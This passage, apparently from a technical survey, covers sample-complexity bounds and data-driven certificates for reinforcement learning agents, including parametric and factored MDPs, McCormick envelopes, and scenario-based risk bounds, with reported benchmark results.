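| Fixed | $(SA/x^2 + S^2A/x)\log H$, where $x = \varepsilon/H$ | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| Fixed | $SA/x^2 + S^8A^3/x$ | 6 × 10²⁶ |

The second row is the guarantee by Zhang and colleagues, where $K$ is the number of episodes. It has no burn-in, but its logarithmic factor here is about 370 million. The fourth row is ORLC's guarantee. The last row is the 2026 result by Zhou and colleagues, which removes the dependence on the horizon entirely when the total reward is at most 1. For 50 steps, this removes a factor of only $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ from the older bound in the row above, and the term $S^8A^3/x$ makes the new bound far worse unless $x$ is extremely small.

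The proven lower bound is much smaller. It is $SAH^3\ln(1/\delta)/(3{,}456\,\varepsilon^2)$ and requires ε to be at most $H/24$, about 4% of the maximum return, so it does not cover an error of 10%. At 4% and δ = 0.05, it gives roughly 110,000 episodes. (This is approximate because the basic theorem assumes that the states fill a complete tree.)

Other recent work leaves the rate unchanged. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ as the optimum, and cites a result by Ridel and Cohen that an agent can prepare for $M$ reward functions with the same leading term, up to powers of $\log M$. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) study an agent that draws one model from its Bayesian posterior before each episode and follows the best policy for that model. They prove that it matches the corresponding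 regret rate, $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, under any prior. Their result bounds the average regret over environments drawn from the prior, so it isn't a PAC guarantee for a particular environment.

### Bounds known beforehand and certificates computed from data

A bound known before sampling has to cover the hardest environment of a given size, where all actions look almost the same and outcomes are as random as a coin toss. It also assumes that the agent must learn about every state, and each inequality in its proof adds some slack. A certificate uses the counts from the actual environment, so it is tighter if outcomes are predictable or most states don't matter.

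Suppose the environment with 1,000 states contains a corridor of 50 states, in each of which one action earns a reward of 1 and leads to the next state. A mishap would end the rewards, but none ever occurs. The agent divides δ = 0.05 equally among the 4,000 state-action pairs and uses the Beta test. After 4,500 runs down the corridor, it can certify a return of 45. No policy can earn more than 50, so this one is within 5 of the optimum, even if the agent has tried nothing else. Finding the corridor takes additional runs, but certifying the policy takes far fewer than the 400,000 episodes given by the minimax formula.

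Bounds known beforehand are useful for planning. If the allowed error is a fixed fraction $x$ of the maximum return, the rate becomes $SAH/x^2$, so doubling the horizon doubles the number of runs required and halving the error quadruples it. A lower bound can also show that a plan is impossible. For example, no algorithm can guarantee an error of 4% in every environment of this size with 10,000 runs, so a user who wants that error has to use extra knowledge of the environment's structure. A certificate can't be used for planning in this way, because its value is unknown until the data are collected.

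Some bounds depend on the environment. Steier describes bounds for best-policy identification that are lower when the best action is clearly better than the others or when hard states are difficult to reach. Zhang and colleagues prove regret bounds that are lower when the environment is nearly deterministic. Such bounds explain why algorithms often do much better in practice than in the worst case, but a user can't calculate them in advance because they depend on the unknown probabilities.

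### Checking a reported gain

When a paper reports that a method needs ten or fifty times fewer samples, the following questions help to judge the figure.

1. Did all methods use the same data? If so, the comparison isolates the statistics. If each method chooses its own samples, as in the tests by Kueffner and colleagues, the comparison is closer to real use, but better exploration also contributes to the score.
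2. How did the researchers count timeouts? The value test's score of 1.3 includes a penalty for one timeout, and without that model it is 1.1. Doubling the penalty would raise its score by only about 5%, because the score is a geometric mean over many models. A short time limit also favours methods that compute quickly, even if the paper claims to measure only samples.
3. Does the certificate concern the learned policy or the optimal one? A ranking by the gap between the two bounds may not hold for a user who needs only the lower one. Some papers instead plot the true performance of the learned policy, which the researchers can calculate only because they know the model.
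4. Did anyone test the coverage? A method can look efficient because its intervals are too narrow. Kueffner and colleagues ran statistical tests of whether their inference methods keep the promised error rate. For a whole learning run, a test should count the run as a failure if any certificate along the way is false. Even with no failures at all, it takes 59 independent runs to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.05, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.0001.
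5. Do the methods have the same error budget and make the same assumptions? A method that knows the support will usually look good beside one that knows only a minimum transition probability.
6. Is the baseline a fair one? An old implementation may contain errors or have poor settings. Correcting it, as Kueffner and colleagues did with the 2019 method, makes the comparison fairer, but the score is then not that of the original program.
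7. What does a sample cost? If a robot needs ten minutes per run, saving 1,000 runs saves a week, and an extra hour of computation hardly matters. In a simulator that completes 10,000 runs per second, the same saving is worth a tenth of a second.

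## Using known structure for tighter certificates, and what it costs

An agent often knows more about its environment than the possible successors of each action. It may know that a component fails at the same rate wherever it is used, or know a formula that links the success rates in many places to a few unknown quantities. Each sample then gives information about many transitions, so the certificate rises faster. However, the agent has to solve extra optimisation problems, and the certificate holds only if the knowledge is correct.

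### Pooling counts of the same probability

In a parametric MDP, each transition probability is an expression such as $\theta$, $1-\theta$ or $0.8\,\theta_1 + 0.2\,\theta_2$, where each $\theta$ is a parameter with a fixed but unknown value. The user supplies the expressions, and the agent learns about the parameters from data.

The simplest way to use the expressions is parameter tying. If the same expression $f$ labels several transitions, the agent adds up their counts:

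$$K_f = \sum k(s,a,s'), \qquad N_f = \sum n(s,a).$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent tried action $a$ in state $s$, $k(s,a,s')$ is the number of those tries that led to $s'$, and both sums run over the transitions labelled $f$. The agent computes one confidence interval from $K_f$ successes in $N_f$ tries and assigns it to all of these transitions. It also divides the error budget δ among the distinct expressions that contain a parameter, rather than among all transitions.

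Suppose the delivery robot has to pass five doors with the same type of lock, and each door has opened in 180 of 200 tries. With δ = 0.05 and a separate Hoeffding interval for each door, the lower bound on each door's opening probability is 0.785, so the certified probability of passing all five is 0.30. Pooling the data gives 900 successes in 1,000 tries and a lower bound of 0.857, which raises the certified probability to 0.46. If the locks really open 90% of the time, the true probability of passing all five is 0.59.

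*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) applies tying when the agent has only a fixed record of past runs. The agent must find a policy that, with high probability, is at most slightly worse than the one that produced the record. The method copies the old policy wherever an action has too few samples. Pooling gives more actions enough samples, so the agent can improve on the old policy in more places.

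They also remove some actions before using any data. For each action, they compute its value if every transition leads to the best possible successor and its value if every transition leads to the worst. An action is unnecessary if its best-case value is below the worst-case value of another action in the same state. They report that the combined techniques improve sample efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

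Pooling requires exactly equal probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues pool any two transitions with the same expression, while Engelen and colleagues pool two actions only if all the expressions on their transitions match. Engelen and colleagues need the stricter rule because they build a single estimated model, and frequencies from different pools might not add up to 1. An interval MDP avoids this problem because its intervals only need to contain at least one set of probabilities that adds up to 1.

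### Projecting intervals into parameter space

Tying cannot help when two transitions depend on the same parameters through different expressions. Schnitzer and colleagues handle this case by converting every interval into a constraint on the parameters. Their example is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a message gets through depends on the unknown reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the channels and on known coefficients $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the rover's position. If the agent has learned an interval $[l,u]$ for this probability, the parameters must satisfy

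$$l \le v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 \le u.$$

To put numbers to this, suppose there are three positions:

| Position | Probability of success | Learned interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8\,\theta_1 + 0.2\,\theta_2$ | [0.60, 0.70] |
| 2 | $0.2\,\theta_1 + 0.8\,\theta_2$ | [0.50, 0.60] |
| 3, never visited | $0.5\,\theta_1 + 0.5\,\theta_2$ | [0, 1] |

Each interval confines $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ to a strip of the plane. The parallelogram where the first two strips overlap contains all parameter values consistent with the data. The probability at position 3 is the average of the other two, so it must lie between 0.55 and 0.65, even though the rover has never sent a message from there.

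An interval for position 3 can also tighten the intervals for positions 1 and 2. If the rover later learns an interval of [0.62, 0.80] for position 3, the probabilities at positions 1 and 2 must add up to at least 1.24. The probability at position 2 is at most 0.60, so the probability at position 1 is at least 0.64. By the same reasoning, the lower bound for position 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

In general, let $\mathcal{D}$ be the range of parameter values the user considers possible. The parameter region is

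$$\mathcal{R} = \{\theta \in \mathcal{D} : l_f \le f(\theta) \le u_f \text{ for every expression } f\}.$$

In their soundness theorem, Schnitzer and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, in which case the worst-case value of any policy over $\mathcal{R}$ is a lower bound on its true value. If all the intervals are correct, the true parameters satisfy every constraint, so they lie in $\mathcal{R}$. The rest of the proof is the same as for any other uncertainty set.

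Projection itself uses none of the error budget, because it only draws consequences from intervals the agent already has. It requires only that all the intervals be correct at once, so a confidence sequence for each expression, such as the Beta test of Kueffner and colleagues, would keep the certificate valid at every update.

### Four sets the agent can solve

Shared parameters make the exact worst case NP-hard to find in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge the uncertainty set until it is rectangular. They compare four such relaxations:

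- **Plain intervals** are the tied intervals without any projection.
- **Parameter-wise intervals** start from the lowest and highest value of each parameter in $\mathcal{R}$. The agent then computes the range of every expression as if the parameters could vary independently between these limits.
- **Expression-wise intervals** give the lowest and highest value that each expression takes anywhere in $\mathcal{R}$.
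- **The rectangular set** contains, for each state and action, exactly the distributions that some point of $\mathcal{R}$ produces. The opponent must respect all the constraints within one action but may pick a different point of $\mathcal{R}$ for the next.

For the rover, the intervals are:

| Position | Plain | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.60, 0.70] | [0.57, 0.73] | [0.60, 0.70] |
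| 2 | [0.50, 0.60] | [0.47, 0.63] | [0.50, 0.60] |
| 3 | [0, 1] | [0.52, 0.68] | [0.55, 0.65] |

The parameter-wise intervals are much better than the plain ones at position 3 but worse at positions 1 and 2. The data are consistent with $\theta_1$ as low as 0.60 or $\theta_2$ as low as 0.43, but not with both at once, and the parameter-wise method ignores this link. Intersecting the parameter-wise intervals with the plain ones is always sound, so an agent that uses the parameter-wise method should do this.

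The rectangular set differs from the expression-wise intervals only if an action has at least three successors. With two successors, one expression determines the whole distribution, so its range already contains all the information. For a case with three, suppose the rover picks a channel by tossing a coin. The message arrives over channel 1 with probability $0.5\,\theta_1$, over channel 2 with probability $0.5\,\theta_2$, and otherwise gets lost. If these outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the worst-case expected value is 0.425 with expression-wise intervals and 0.433 with the rectangular set. The lower value requires $\theta_1 = 0.6$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, which would give position 1 a success probability of 0.58, outside its interval.

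Even the rectangular set gives looser bounds than necessary when a run uses the same parameter more than once. Schnitzer and colleagues give an example in which two actions succeed with probabilities $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, and both have the learned interval [0.4, 0.7]. Together the intervals imply that $\theta$ lies in [0.4, 0.6]. If a run needs both actions to succeed, its true probability is $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is between 0.24 and 0.25. The rectangular set lets the opponent use $\theta = 0.4$ for the first action and $\theta = 0.6$ for the second, so it guarantees only 0.16. Its upper bound is 0.36, compared with 0.49 for the plain intervals.

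The sets are nested as follows:

$$\text{plain} \supseteq \text{expression-wise} \supseteq \text{rectangular} \supseteq \text{exact}, \qquad \text{parameter-wise} \supseteq \text{expression-wise}.$$

A smaller set gives a certificate at least as high, but the agent pays for it with linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. While the expressions are linear, $\mathcal{R}$ is a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the costs are:

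| Set | Before value iteration | For each action in every iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing extra | Sort the successors |
| Parameter-wise | Two linear programs per parameter | Sort the successors |
| Expression-wise | Two linear programs per expression | Sort the successors |
| Rectangular | Nothing extra | One linear program |
| Rectangular, with listed corners | List the corners of $\mathcal{R}$ | Try every corner |

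The expression-wise programs are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel. The programs for the rectangular set all have the same constraints, and their objectives change little from one iteration to the next. A solver can therefore start from the previous solution, which is often still optimal. Listing the corners replaces these programs with simple sums, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

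### Linear bounds for products of parameters

Some expressions contain products of parameters. In an underwater glider benchmark, one parameter describes how strongly the current pushes the vehicle sideways, and another describes how strongly it pushes the vehicle up or down. The probabilities of combined drift contain the product of the two. The constraints then have curved boundaries, so linear programming no longer applies directly.

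McCormick envelopes, which date from 1976, restore linearity. The agent replaces each product $xy$ by a new variable $z$ and adds four linear inequalities. If $x$ lies in $[\underline x, \overline x]$ and $y$ in $[\underline y, \overline y]$, they are

$$z \ge \underline y\,x + \underline x\,y - \underline x\,\underline y, \qquad z \ge \overline y\,x + \overline x\,y - \overline x\,\overline y,$$

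$$z \le \underline y\,x + \overline x\,y - \overline x\,\underline y, \qquad z \le \overline y\,x + \underline x\,y - \underline x\,\overline y.$$

The first inequality comes from expanding $(x-\underline x)(y-\underline y) \ge 0$, which holds because neither factor can be negative. The other three come from the remaining combinations of bounds. The true product satisfies all four, so the relaxed region still contains the true parameters.

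The envelope lets $z$ differ from the true product by at most a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, in either direction. If both variables range over [0, 1] and both equal 0.5, the inequalities allow any $z$ from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. With ranges of [0.4, 0.6], they allow only 0.24 to 0.26.

Narrow ranges are therefore useful, and the agent can derive them from the constraints. Suppose the data show that $\theta_1\theta_2$ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and that both parameters start with the range [0, 1]. The inequalities then include $z \le \theta_1$ and $z \le \theta_2$, so both parameters must be at least 0.5. The agent replaces the ranges with [0.5, 1] and rebuilds the envelope, whose largest error drops from 0.25 to about 0.06. Schnitzer and colleagues repeat this tightening, solving two linear programs per variable in each round, until the ranges stop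 improving or they reach a maximum number of rounds. The whole procedure runs once, before value iteration starts.

For a product of three parameters, the agent first replaces $\theta_1\theta_2$ with $z_{12}$ and then $z_{12}\,\theta_3$ with another variable. The order of multiplication can affect how tight the result is.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Schnitzer and colleagues added the methods to the model checker PRISM and tested them on six benchmarks in three sizes each. They collected 100,000 trajectories with random actions and gave all the methods the same data, with a confidence of 0.999. Five of the instances show the range of outcomes:

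| Instance | Plain | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise | Rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting Game (150) | [17.5, 263] | [56.5, 65.5] | [56.5, 65.5] | [56.5, 65.5] |
| Mars Rover (50, 50) | [0, 0.797] | [0.177, 0.833] | [0.488, 0.515] | timeout |
| Aircraft (200, 40) | [0.628, 0.92] | [0.55, 0.928] | [0.754, 0.85] | [0.769, 0.838] |
| Engagement (1000) | [39.1, 45.4] | [24, 687] | [41.3, 43.8] | [41.3, 43.8] |
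| Parallel Betting (20) | [13, 110] | [25.4, 31.7] | timeout | timeout |

The figures are the worst-case and best-case values of a policy that is optimal in the true environment. Using the same policy throughout makes the comparison fair, but a learning agent does not know that policy. When the aim is to maximise a value, the agent's certificate would be at least as high as that policy's worst-case value, because the agent picks the policy with the best worst case.

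In the Betting Game, a player starts with 10 coins and bets for 150 rounds, and the chance of winning a large bet depends on the player's current wealth. The model has 7,147 expressions but only two parameters. Random betting probably produces few samples for most expressions that involve wealthy players, so the plain intervals for those expressions are wide. The two parameters can be learned from common situations and then determine the remaining expressions, which shrinks the gap between the bounds from 245.5 coins to 9.

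The improvement is even larger for the Mars Rover, where the guaranteed probability of mission success rises from 0 with plain intervals to 0.488 with expression-wise intervals.

Engagement models a company that tries to win over a customer at minimal cost, so the relevant bound is the upper one. Its five parameters are the shares of five customer types and must add up to 1. The parameter-wise method ignores this constraint and produces an upper bound of 687, compared with 45.4 for plain intervals.

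The sizes and total running times in seconds were:

| Instance | States | Parameters | Expressions | Plain | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise | Rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting Game (150) | 93,825 | 2 | 7,147 | 25 | 38 | 53 | 38 |
| Mars Rover (50, 50) | 191,868 | 6 | 643 | 92 | 137 | 115 | over 7,200 |
| Aircraft (200, 40) | 294,458 | 6 | 2,881 | 688 | 878 | 883 | 4,464 |
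| Engagement (1000) | 19,994 | 5 | 61 | 70 | 58 | 66 | 95 |
| Parallel Betting (20) | 151,556 | 3 | 185,209 | 21 | 666 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

Expression-wise intervals take little more computation than plain ones in four of these instances. In Parallel Betting, 185,209 expressions require 370,418 linear programs, and the method exceeded the two-hour limit. The rectangular set also failed on all three Mars Rover instances, although they have only six parameters.

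A tighter set sometimes saves time, because value iteration can need many more iterations when the worst case is extremely bad. On the largest glider grid, plain intervals gave an upper bound of 35,254 steps on the expected travel time, and the calculation took 53 seconds. With parameter-wise intervals, the bound was 76.1 steps and the calculation took 4 seconds.

One row of the published results is inconsistent. For the glider on a 51 by 47 grid, plain intervals give [62.3, 20001] and expression-wise intervals give [58.8, 59.1]. The first range should contain the second because plain intervals give the wider uncertainty set, but it doesn't. The relative gap printed beside the plain result implies a true value of about 68, so the two results probably come from different versions of the benchmark. The other rows are consistent with the nesting of the sets.

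Schnitzer and colleagues also tried ellipsoids in parameter space, fitted by regression. They conclude that projected intervals are consistently tighter, but in their largest Aircraft instance the ellipsoid gave tighter expression-wise bounds, [0.768, 0.844] compared with [0.754, 0.85] from the projected intervals. The comparison is also uneven, because the inequality behind the ellipsoid holds at all sample sizes at once and the intervals are valid at only one. On the other hand, the regression as they describe it counts the success and the failure of a single try as two observations, which makes the ellipsoid smaller than its stated confidence justifies.

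In a second experiment, each method chose its own trajectories by optimistic exploration and rebuilt its model whenever a count doubled. The instances were smaller, with 99 to 5,139 states, because the agent had to solve the model many times. The rectangular set gave the best guarantees throughout and needed up to ten times fewer trajectories than plain intervals to reach the same guarantee. The expression-wise intervals did almost as well. Part of this gain comes from better exploration, since a tighter set also gives the explorer a more accurate estimate of the best case.

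### When the assumed structure is wrong

Projected constraints can contradict each other. If the agent infers that $\theta$ lies in [0.7, 0.8] and that $1-\theta$ lies in [0.4, 0.5], no value of $\theta$ satisfies both, and the region $\mathcal{R}$ is empty. If the parametric model is correct, $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, so it is empty with probability at most δ. An empty region is therefore statistical evidence against the model, and the agent obtains it without running a separate test.

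However, a wrong model can also leave the region non-empty and make the certificate false. Suppose the user wrongly assumes that routes A and B have the same success rate θ. Route B has succeeded in 82 of 100 tries and route A in 5 of 10. At the robot's usual error allowance, the Hoeffding intervals are [0.67, 0.97] for B and [0.03, 0.97] for A. Their overlap is [0.67, 0.97], so the agent certifies a success rate of at least 0.67 for both routes. If A's true rate is 0.50, its certificate is false, even though each interval contains its route's true rate.

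Without the assumption, the agent would certify only 0.03 for A, which is true. At the same observed rate, A would need about 75 tries before the intervals separated and exposed the mistake. The test can detect only contradictions larger than the intervals' width, so it is weakest where data are scarce, which is also where the agent relies most on the assumed structure.

Tying can hide the mistake completely. If the agent pools the two routes, it gets 87 successes in 110 tries and a single interval, with no second interval to compare it against. To test whether two transitions share an expression, the agent first has to compute a separate interval for each.

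When the region is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend falling back on the original intervals, which they say are never empty because each contains the observed frequency. This is safe for intervals computed separately for each transition, but tied intervals depend on the same doubtful model, and frequencies from different pools need not add up to 1. A careful agent would therefore keep separate intervals as a fallback and allocate part of the error budget to them in advance.

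### Environments made of separate components

Another common structure is a state made up of components that each depend on only a few others. Osband and Van Roy (2014) give the example of a production line in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, where only a machine's direct neighbours can influence it in one time step. Ten machines with three conditions each have 59,049 joint states, and a learner that ignores the structure has to estimate a distribution for each state and action. But each machine's next condition depends on at most three machines, which have 27 combinations of conditions, so 270 small distributions per action are enough.

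Osband and Van Roy proved that regret in a factored model can grow with the number of parameters needed to describe the model instead of the number of states. They assumed that the learner knows which components influence which, and left planning to a separate algorithm. Finding the optimal policy for a factored model can take exponential time, even if the model has a short description.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* adds certificates to this setting. The agent learns an uncertainty set for each component and combines them by multiplication. If the components are independent given the current state and action,

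$$P(s,a,s') = \prod_i P_i(s,a,s'_i),$$

where $s'_i$ is the next value of component $i$. The agent divides the error budget among the component probabilities, which are usually far fewer than the transitions of the full model.

The combined uncertainty set is not convex, because averaging two product distributions usually makes the components correlated, so the result is not a product. The agent can still find the worst case exactly. The expected value is linear in each component's distribution when the others are fixed, so the worst case always occurs at a combination of corners, one from each component's set, and the agent can try every combination. The number of combinations can be enormous when components have many possible outcomes.

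The quickest alternative is interval arithmetic, which multiplies the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together. PRISM's modelling language combines interval models in this way. In the paper's example, one component succeeds with a probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and the other with a probability $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The intervals for the four joint outcomes are:

| Outcome | Probability | Interval | Impossible distribution | True distribution with $pq = 0.18$ |
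|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | $pq$ | [0.02, 0.18] | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Only the first succeeds | $p(1-q)$ | [0.14, 0.54] | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Only the second succeeds | $(1-p)q$ | [0.04, 0.24] | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Both fail | $(1-p)(1-q)$ | [0.28, 0.72] | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Each probability in the fourth column lies within its interval, and the probabilities sum to 1. But $pq$ can be 0.18 only if $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$, and the other three probabilities must then have the values in the last column. The intervals also allow the first component to succeed with probability 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.16, which is below the agent's lower bound of 0.2 on $p$.

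McCormick envelopes keep $p$ and $q$ as variables and use them to constrain each product. In this example, they exclude the impossible distribution and recover the bound of 0.2 exactly. But the agent then has to solve a linear program for each action in every iteration. For two components with five outcomes each, the program has 121 constraints, and the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of components.

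The researchers tested seven models with component probabilities uncertain by 0.025 in either direction. These four show the range of results, with times in seconds in brackets:

| Model | Exact, by corners | Interval arithmetic | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, probability of safe arrival | 0.73 (2,536) | 0.65 (6) | 0.73 (44) |
| Stock trading, reward | 25.43 (68) | 17.60 (16) | 25.43 (68) |
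| Chain, expected steps | 331 (778) | 451 (0.6) | 331 (8) |
| System administration, reward | 50.70 (67) | 46.66 (34) | 50.70 (64) |

The McCormick result matched the exact one to the printed precision in all 42 combinations of model and uncertainty level, although the theory guarantees this only for a single product. Interval arithmetic got worse as the uncertainty grew. With an uncertainty of 0.1, it guaranteed the aircraft only a 0.004 probability of arriving safely, while the true worst case was 0.04.

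In the learning experiments, a standard learner that ignored the structure collected a million trajectories. The researchers then measured how many trajectories the factored methods needed to reach the same guarantee, at a confidence of 0.9999:

| Domain | Guarantee | L1 balls | Interval arithmetic | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.50 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Frozen lake | 72.84 steps | 120,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
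| Stock trading | 3.90 | 550,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| System administration | 35.34 | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |
| Drone delivery | 0.07 | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 |

With McCormick envelopes, the factored learner needed 14 to 77 times fewer trajectories than the standard learner in the first four domains. The factor was about 770 for the drones, but that result is less useful because the guarantee at that point was a success probability of only 0.07. Some of the gain comes from pooling, since the factored learner adds up the counts of all components that follow the same distribution, while the standard learner pools nothing. The experiment therefore does not show how much factoring contributes on its own.

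Better use of samples also made up for the harder calculations. The total running time to reach the guarantee fell from 51,634 to 3,108 seconds for system administration and from 872 to 290 seconds for the aircraft.

### Choosing a set

An agent can try several relaxations on the same data and report the highest certificate. This uses no more of the error budget, because every relaxation is valid whenever the original intervals are. The choice of relaxation therefore depends only on computing time.

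For parametric models, the number of expressions and parameters narrows it down:

- **Up to about 10,000 expressions:** use expression-wise intervals. The largest number that finished in the experiments was 9,768, and preparing that model took 47 seconds. If every action has two successors, the rectangular set cannot improve on them.
- **Two parameters and linear expressions:** the rectangular set with listed corners is also practical, as in the Betting Game. Products of parameters add variables, which makes listing the corners much harder.
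- **Hundreds of thousands of expressions:** use parameter-wise intervals and intersect them with the plain ones. The agent can then compute expression-wise intervals for only the transitions that its current policy uses. Any mixture of these intervals is sound.

For factored models, trying all the corners works well when every component has two outcomes, because each component's set then has only two corners. This is why the exact method was as fast as McCormick envelopes for system administration. With more outcomes per component, McCormick envelopes are the better default. Interval arithmetic suits problems with a fast simulator, because the agent can make up for the looser set with more runs.

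Whether an even tighter set is worthwhile depends on how long samples take to collect. On the largest Aircraft instance, moving from expression-wise intervals to the rectangular set took an extra 3,581 seconds and narrowed the gap from 0.096 to 0.069. Since interval widths shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, the agent could get the same improvement from about 94,000 additional trajectories. The extra computation is therefore faster if a trajectory takes more than about 0.04 seconds to collect. A physical robot takes far longer than that, but a fast simulator may take less.

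This calculation applies to solving the model once. An agent that updates its policy hundreds of times during learning would spend the extra hour at every update. It can instead explore with expression-wise intervals and compute the rectangular set only for the final certificate.

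## When the policy will meet a different environment

A delivery robot that ignores the weather certifies a value close to 0.90 for route A. This is a weighted average of 0.95 on dry days and 0.70 on wet ones, so it is too high if tomorrow is wet. To certify a value for tomorrow, the agent needs an assumption that links the environments it has sampled to the one it will face. It can assume that one distribution generates them all, or that the new environment lies within a known distance of the old one.

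### Environments drawn from an unknown distribution

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* assumes a common distribution $\mathbb{P}$. Each draw θ, such as the wind on a particular day, determines an MDP. The agent sees neither θ nor the transition probabilities, but it can collect trajectories in several sampled environments. Let $J(\pi,\theta)$ be the value of policy π in environment θ. The violation risk of a promised value $\tilde J$ is the probability that a new environment gives the policy less than that:

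$$\mathrm{risk}(\pi,\tilde J) = \mathbb{P}\big[J(\pi,\theta) < \tilde J\,\big].$$

The method has four steps:

1. Sample environments independently and split them into a training group and a verification group.
2. Learn an interval MDP for each training environment. Merge them by giving each transition the smallest lower end and the largest upper end, and compute the robust policy for the merged model.
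3. Learn an interval MDP for each of the $N$ verification environments, and compute the policy's worst-case value in each.
4. Report the lowest of these $N$ values as $\tilde J$, with an upper bound ε on the violation risk.

For the robot, each day is an environment. After enough runs on enough days, the merged interval for route A spans about 0.70 to 0.95, while B's stays near 0.80, so the robust policy takes B.

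Because of the split, the agent chooses its policy before it sees the verification data. The certificate therefore needs to cover only that policy, and step 2 needs no guarantee. The agent can use linearly updating intervals in step 2 or replace that step with a different learning method. For goals with a deadline, it can also replace step 3 by running the policy many times in each verification environment and counting successes.

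### How the two error probabilities combine

The bound ε comes from the scenario approach, an optimisation method that samples random cases, plans for the worst of them, and bounds the probability that a new case is worse. Suppose first that the agent knows the policy's exact value in each of the $N$ sampled environments. The risk that the policy's value in a new environment is below the lowest of these can exceed ε only if none of the $N$ samples came from the worst fraction ε of environments, which has probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this equal to the allowed error η gives $\varepsilon = 1-\eta^{1/N}$. With 300 environments and η = 0.01, ε is about 0.015.

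In fact the agent has only a lower bound for each environment, and each bound is false with probability at most γ. Requiring all of them to be valid would be wasteful, so the theorem requires only $K$ valid bounds, without knowing which ones they are. If at least $K$ are valid, the reported minimum is no higher than the $(N-K+1)$-th lowest true value. With probability at least 1 − η, the risk is then at most the ε that solves

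$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=0}^{N-K}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}}_{\text{unlucky choice of environments}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\binom{N}{i}(1-\gamma)^i\gamma^{N-i}}_{\text{fewer than } K \text{ valid bounds}} \;=\; \eta.$$

The two error probabilities simply add up, by the union bound. The theorem holds for every $K$, so the user can try several and keep the smallest ε. For $N$ = 300, γ = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the results are:

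| False bounds tolerated ($N-K$) | Chance of more false bounds | Error left for the choice of environments | Risk bound ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0296 | none | no solution |
| 1 | 0.00044 | 0.00956 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.000004 | 0.009996 | 0.028 |

With these settings, the paper reports a bound of 0.027, slightly more cautious than the theorem requires. Setting γ to 0.00001 would make the individual models more reliable, so the agent could require all 300 bounds to be valid and ε would fall to 0.016. For a model with 1,000 unknown transitions, this change would widen Hoeffding intervals by only about 7%.

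Sampling more trajectories in the same environments can raise $\tilde J$, but lowering ε requires more environments. Even when the values are known exactly, a risk bound of 0.001 at η = 0.01 requires 4,603 environments, which would take more than twelve years to collect for a robot that encounters one a day.

### Six benchmarks, and the effect of discarding the worst samples

The experiments used 600 environments, half for training and half for verification, with up to a million trajectories in each. The Firewire protocol was an exception, with 150 environments for verification. Only a simulator can supply that much data. To estimate the true risk, the researchers evaluated each policy in 1,000 new environments. In the table, "worst true value" is the policy's value in the worst sampled environment. Lower values are better for Firewire and the chain.

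| Benchmark | Worst true value | Certified value | Risk: bound / observed | After discarding 5 | After discarding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% / 0.3% | 5.2% / 2.3% | 7.5% / 5.7% |
| Aircraft | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% / 0.4% | 5.2% / 1.7% | 7.5% / 4.6% |
| Firewire | 0.195 | 0.197 | 5.5% / 0.4% | 10.3% / 3.9% | 14.6% / 8.1% |
| Vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% / 0.4% | 5.2% / 1.8% | 7.5% / 3.3% |
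| Betting game | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% / 0.5% | 5.2% / 1.6% | 7.5% / 2.6% |
| Chain | 127.2 | 128.0 | 2.7% / 0.2% | 5.2% / 3.2% | 7.5% / 5.4% |

The observed risks are much lower than the bounds, as one would expect. On average, the probability that a new environment is worse than the worst of 300 earlier ones is 1/301, or about 0.3%. The bounds are higher because they must hold for 99% of possible samples.

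The chain benchmark shows the weakness of merging intervals. Its two actions move the agent forward with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and $p$ varies between environments. The policy from the merged model needed 485 steps in the worst sampled environment, while a policy from robust meta reinforcement learning, which trains directly on the worst sampled environments, needed 127. An agent that picks its action by tossing a fair coin moves forward half the time whatever $p$ is, and needs 126 steps on average. The meta-learned policy probably does something similar, but such a policy can't be derived from the merged model, which treats the two actions as unrelated. The merged model's policy did better on the vehicle benchmark, where it succeeded with probability 0.785 in the worst environment, while the meta-learned policy almost never succeeded.

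Discarding the $k$ lowest values before taking the minimum raises the certified value but also the risk. If the values are exact, the new risk bound is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for $k$ failures in $N$ tries. Suppose we want to certify route A for dry days only. Discarding 75 of 300 days removes all the wet ones in almost every sample, so we can certify a value close to 0.95, but with a risk bound of about 0.32, compared with a true risk of 0.20.

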